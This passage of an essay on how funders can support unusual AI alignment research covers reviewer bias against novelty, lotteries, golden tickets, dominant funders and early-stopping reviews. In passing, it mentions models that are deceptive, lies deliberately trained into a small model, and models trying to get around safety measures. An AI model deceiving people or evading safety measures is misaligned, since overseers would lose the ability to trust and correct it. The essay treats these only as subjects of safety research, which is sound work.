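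One proposal is for funders to coordinate what people work on. A sensible gambler facing several slot machines mostly plays the one that has paid best but occasionally tries another. A perfectly organised field could do the same by having a few laboratories always test the less promising options. Nobody can order academics to do this, but a funder can give most of its money to the approaches that look best and reserve smaller amounts for the rest. If another funder already supports a topic heavily, it can support other topics instead.

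Wu and O'Connor add that some groups can't easily change topic, because they have specialised equipment or would need long retraining. They suggest protecting such groups with long grants when their approach becomes unpopular. They also think it may be fair to compensate people who take on less promising work, since they are less likely to make discoveries they can take credit for. The right amount of exploration is higher when accuracy matters more than speed, and much higher when a poor option today might lead to a better one later. This doesn't settle how much alignment researchers should explore, since many of them want both accuracy and speed.

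Another proposal is to make companies share their research, so that they can't learn from everyone else's work while hiding their own. A law could require them to publish after a fixed period, which would leave them some reason to pay for the research, or patents could protect them while they publish. In alignment, this would help people outside the companies learn which methods had already failed on the newest models. But some safety findings also explain how to misuse a model, so the law would need exceptions, and companies would be tempted to use these to hide results that were merely embarrassing.

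Wu and O'Connor also recommend promoting work by scholars whom others tend to ignore. They mention interviews in which faculty of colour at a mostly white university said colleagues devalued their topics and methods. Since ignored groups often ended up better informed in the simulations, others would benefit from listening to them. People with different backgrounds might also think of hypotheses that nobody else would. An alignment funder could act on this cheaply by seeking applications from people its staff don't know. But being ignored makes someone better informed only if they read widely, and some people are ignored because their work is poor.

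Variety can also help people who want to delay a conclusion. Tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A company can fund scientists whose methods already tend to give convenient answers, without influencing what they conclude. An AI company could do the same with tests that tend to make its models look safe. A funder that wants to support neglected approaches should therefore check who else is funding them, and why.

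### How reviewers treat novelty

Money reserved for unusual work won't help much if reviewers mark it down. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they do, during a real research grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers evaluated 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them. The study measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the literature.

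Boudreau and colleagues found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals got lower scores. Hiding the applicants' names did not prevent this, and averaging more reviewers' scores would not help if they all make the same mistake. The researchers think reviewers tend to misunderstand ideas outside what they know. They tried to rule out other explanations, but could not exclude that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

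Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, probably because experts notice more faults. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, its rank would have changed by more than 30 places on average. This result suggests that interpretability researchers could be the toughest critics of interpretability proposals, although an alignment funder might worry that they would favour them. Raw scores aren't comparable when one proposal goes to close experts and another to outsiders, so it would be better to ask the same reviewers to rank several proposals from one area.

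The European Research Council (ERC) should be more open to unusual work, since it tells its panels not to avoid risk. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied its grants from 2007 to 2013, when about one application in ten succeeded. They classed about 14% of applicants as highly novel, meaning that at least one of the applicant's papers from the previous five years was in the top 1% of its field for new combinations of cited journals.

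Applicants with a highly novel record succeeded about as often as everyone else, but they were also more likely to have written a highly cited paper, which panels liked. When Veugelers and colleagues compared applicants with similar citations, output, fields and countries, those with a highly novel record did worse. Their estimates imply that such a record would lower a 10% chance of success to about 7%. A highly cited paper would raise the same 10% chance to about 20%, but only to about 15% if the applicant also had a highly novel record. The penalty for novelty was somewhat larger for early-career applicants, and smaller when the study used a less extreme definition of novelty.

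This evidence concerns applicants' earlier papers, not the projects they proposed, so panels may have had good reasons that don't appear in the data. But a similar pattern appears outside the ERC. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) reports that scientists who did novel work were more likely than others to apply to a Swiss research programme, but received lower ratings and were less likely to be funded. Ke and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which projects with competitive grants were more novel on average than those with internal funding, but less novel among lower-status scientists. An alignment newcomer with an odd idea might therefore do better with a salary from an organisation than with a competitive grant.

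### How far alignment researchers agree about proposals

There is no similar study of novelty in alignment grants, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much alignment and other AI safety researchers agree about which projects are good. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and each proposal received scores from four of them. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

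Before the discussions, researchers who preferred one proposal to another agreed with colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not bring their views closer to those of outside colleagues. When a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, the figure was 68%. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

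For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. This required some guesswork, because often nobody else had scored both proposals. In the 50 pairs where somebody had, agreement was 83%. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time, so a funder can't yet solve the problem by giving the proposals to an AI model.

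The 77% figure therefore applies to fairly clear-cut cases. Funders also have to choose between proposals that look about equally good, and the lower figures are probably more relevant to those choices. Researchers can also agree and be wrong, since ten people who share an assumption can all prefer the same bad project. But if they agree so little on ordinary proposals, Mara can learn very little from a rejection about whether her idea is good.

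### Long grants, lotteries and golden tickets

Funders can protect researchers from short-term judgements by giving them longer grants. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, gives scientists seven years of funding and puts little weight on preliminary results. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with similar ones funded by the National Institutes of Health. As Veugelers and colleagues summarise the study, the Howard Hughes scientists used more novel keywords and produced more hits, but also more flops. One would expect this of people who take more risks. But the institute may have been good at choosing such people, and the comparison can't fully separate this from the effect of the longer grants.

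Veugelers and colleagues found that ERC grants, which last five years and averaged €2 million, did not make recipients significantly more likely overall to produce highly novel papers. Among early-career researchers, recipients' work did become more novel relative to that of applicants rejected in the final round, but this was partly because the rejected applicants cut back on novel work, perhaps because they had learned that it wasn't rewarded. Funders should therefore tell unsuccessful applicants clearly when they were not rejected for being unusual. Otherwise a single rejection may push someone toward safer topics for years.

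Tenure, a permanent university post, offers the most security. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before they got tenure to five years after. About two thirds took up at least one new topic afterwards, though nearly everyone also continued an old one. Their papers more often combined sources in unusual ways, but a smaller share were among the most cited 5%. Publication rates stayed high in laboratory sciences but dropped in subjects such as mathematics and economics.

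This fits the idea that security lets people take risks, but Tripodi and colleagues don't claim that tenure caused the rise in novelty. Publication rates changed abruptly around the year of tenure, while novelty rose gradually and might have risen without tenure. The fall in highly cited papers may be less worrying than it looks. After tenure, papers on new topics were highly cited more often than papers that continued old ones, which suggests that some of the old topics were running out of good problems.

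Funders can also use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. Funders in New Zealand, Germany and Switzerland have used versions of this. Suppose a funder with 100 proposals and money for 20 accepts the top ten, rejects the bottom fifty and draws ten of the remaining forty. A strange proposal ranked 45th now has a 25% chance instead of none, but one ranked 55th still has none. If reviewers misunderstand the most novel work, much of it may never reach the draw. Wu and O'Connor think lotteries suit cases where experts really disagree and there is time to explore. The low agreement between safety researchers suggests that alignment meets the first condition.

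A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal even if the others dislike it. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used golden tickets in a programme for unconventional ideas. Suppose five reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, while a riskier one gets 10, 9, 4, 4 and 3. The safe proposal has the higher average, 7 to 6, but the reviewer who gave the 10 could use a golden ticket to fund the riskier one. Golden tickets suit unusual work because people often disagree sharply about it, and a panel that has to reach consensus tends to reject anything a member strongly dislikes.

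Giving one person the power to take risks doesn't mean they will use it. Veugelers and colleagues describe an American programme for high-risk research whose officers could approve grants without outside review. The officers routinely spent only a small part of the money available, even though several of the projects they funded produced important results. A golden ticket might work better if it expires at the end of the round and nobody blames the reviewer when the project fails. There is still little evidence on whether lotteries or golden tickets lead to more original research.

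### Who pays for alignment research

AI companies pay for much alignment research through their own safety teams. Outside the companies, the dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, which expected to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Its grant to Resolution equals about a sixth of that $1 billion. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, and that a close circle of donors also pays for many of the programmes that train newcomers. Those donors can therefore influence both what newcomers learn and what they later work on.

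Funders may already have made some topics more popular than they would otherwise be. According to the publication Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers." Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in a paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. The early results were also promising, so these remarks don't show that grants caused the boom.

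The advantage of a dominant funder is that it can see most of what the field is doing and pay for what is missing, which is the kind of coordination Wu and O'Connor recommend. But if its staff wrongly think an approach is hopeless, few others can fund it. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 20% chance with any one funder. With five funders who judge independently, its chance of being funded by at least one is 67%. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is still 20%. Independent funders also fund more bad work, because a bad proposal with a 5% chance at each has a 23% chance of being funded by at least one.

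At Coefficient Giving, one person approves a typical grant. This could work a little like a golden ticket, because an unusual project doesn't have to satisfy a committee. But it would increase variety only if the people who approve grants have different tastes.

Regranting spreads funding decisions among several people, each of whom gets a budget from a donor and can fund projects without asking a committee. Manifund, an online funding platform, has done this for AI safety. Regranting is fast and can reach people a large funder has never heard of. Whether it supports neglected ideas depends on who gets the budgets. Regranters who all live in Berkeley and read the same forum might well choose similar projects.

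AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, has looked for neglected approaches more directly. One of its projects trains models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, in the hope that this will make them less deceptive. Most of the alignment researchers who answered a survey it published in 2024 doubted that current research was on track to solve the problem. AE Studio had an interest in that answer, and the respondents may not be typical. The survey also doesn't show which neglected approaches deserve money, because someone can doubt the popular ones and think the alternatives are worse.

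AISI, the British government institute that runs the Alignment Project, mainly uses it to bring in researchers from other fields, and publishes descriptions of open problems they can take up. In one area, AISI is looking for better ways to test whether people can supervise AI on tasks they lack the time or expertise to check, and whether safety measures still work when a model tries to get around them. Many alignment researchers already work on these problems, so the project is more likely to produce new methods than new views of what the problem is. A funder that wants new views would also have to accept proposals on questions it did not choose.

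### Dividing ten projects among approaches

To see what variety could be worth, suppose a funder supports ten projects that all rely on one approach, which has a 30% chance of being sound. If the approach is sound, each project has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of the ten is almost certain to succeed. If it isn't, they all fail. The overall chance of at least one success is therefore about 30%.

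The funder then moves two projects to two separate approaches, each only 5% likely to be sound. Each of these projects has a 2.5% chance of success. The eight that remain still give a 29.9% chance, so the chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − 0.299) × (1 − 0.025)² = 0.333

or about 33%. The funder loses almost nothing, because the ninth and tenth projects were mostly insurance against bad luck that the first eight had already covered. If the funder can find more approaches of the same kind, it should go further:

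| Projects moved to separate approaches | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 36.3% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 38.3% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 36.7% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 22.4% | 0.25 |

The last column shows that every move lowers the average number of successes, so variety is worthwhile only if one success is worth nearly as much as several. That may be true of a general solution to alignment, but it isn't true of practical tools, since each one that works is useful.

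Moving projects also lowers the chance of success if the main approach hasn't been tried enough. Suppose each project succeeds only 5% of the time even when its approach is sound. Ten projects on the main approach then have a 12.0% chance of at least one success, and moving two of them lowers that chance to 10.5%.

The new approaches must also be independent of the old one. If they rest on the same hidden assumption as the main approach, and can be sound only when it is, moving two projects leaves the chance at 29.9%, very slightly worse than before. A funder who counts approaches by name could easily make this mistake, because two methods with different names may both assume, for example, that a model's reasoning is readable, and both fail if it isn't. James Evans's advice to fund many small, disconnected efforts has the same weakness if the efforts are nominally separate but share an assumption.

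Finally, someone has to find approaches with even a 5% chance of being sound, and Refine showed how hard it is to produce them on request. In the calculation, moving two projects would still break even if each new approach had only about a one in 800 chance of being sound. But those projects use money and people's time, and an unsound approach that looks successful could mislead the field. The calculation's numbers are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any alignment approach.

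### How to avoid sheltering bad work

The obvious objection is that most unusual ideas are bad, so protecting them also protects people who should stop pursuing them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives this some support. It gave AI models research literature that stopped at 2025 and compared their proposals with papers researchers published in 2026. Experts judged some of them without knowing which were which. The AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that researchers had ignored those ideas for good reason. But the experts may have undervalued novelty, as reviewers did at the medical school, and a bad idea from an AI model is weak evidence about an unusual idea that a researcher has worked on for a year.

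A funder can complete more sound projects on the same budget by starting many and stopping some early. Suppose twenty unusual projects cost $200,000 a year each for three years, or $12 million in all, and one is sound. If a review after the first year stops 60% of the unsound projects and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones, the funder can use the savings to start about 32 projects for the same $12 million. About 1.5 sound projects should then reach the end, on average.

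But if the review mistakenly stops half of the sound projects, only about 0.8 reach the end, which is worse than having no review. The review has to keep at least 61% of the sound projects to be worth holding. Safety researchers agree so little about proposals that a funder shouldn't assume a panel's general impression will meet that standard, and needs to ask the panel a narrower question than "Is this promising?"

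Agreed signs of failure can help here. Suppose Mara wants three years to develop a new way to catch deceptive models. Before she starts, she and the funder could agree that she will stop if, after eighteen months, her method can't find lies deliberately trained into a small model, or does no better than a much simpler method. The reviewers would then check whether either has happened, without having to decide whether they like the approach. Mara should propose the signs, since she knows the work best, but someone else should check that they aren't too easy to avoid.

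Some theoretical work has no such test. The funder could ask for a specific claim that could turn out to be wrong, such as a theorem Mara expects to prove, or an example that her framework should handle and existing ones can't. If she can't name anything that would make her give up, the funder has a good reason to offer her six months instead of three years.

Outside critics should examine the research before the review date. Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI learned of serious problems late because it mostly hadn't discussed its work with outsiders. A funder could pay someone who doubts Mara's approach to spend two days on it every six months and send the criticisms to her alone. She would have to answer them in writing, but the critic would have no vote on her funding, since a vote might lead her to choose work that pleases the critic and lose the independence the grant was meant to give her.

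Reviews every few months, or reviewers who ask how many papers she has published, would also put Mara under much the same pressure as a one-year grant. A single review halfway through would leave her time to recover from a bad start. The funder should also promise several months' pay if the project stops, on condition that she publishes what she tried. She would then have less reason to hide bad news, and the next person with the same idea could find out why it failed.
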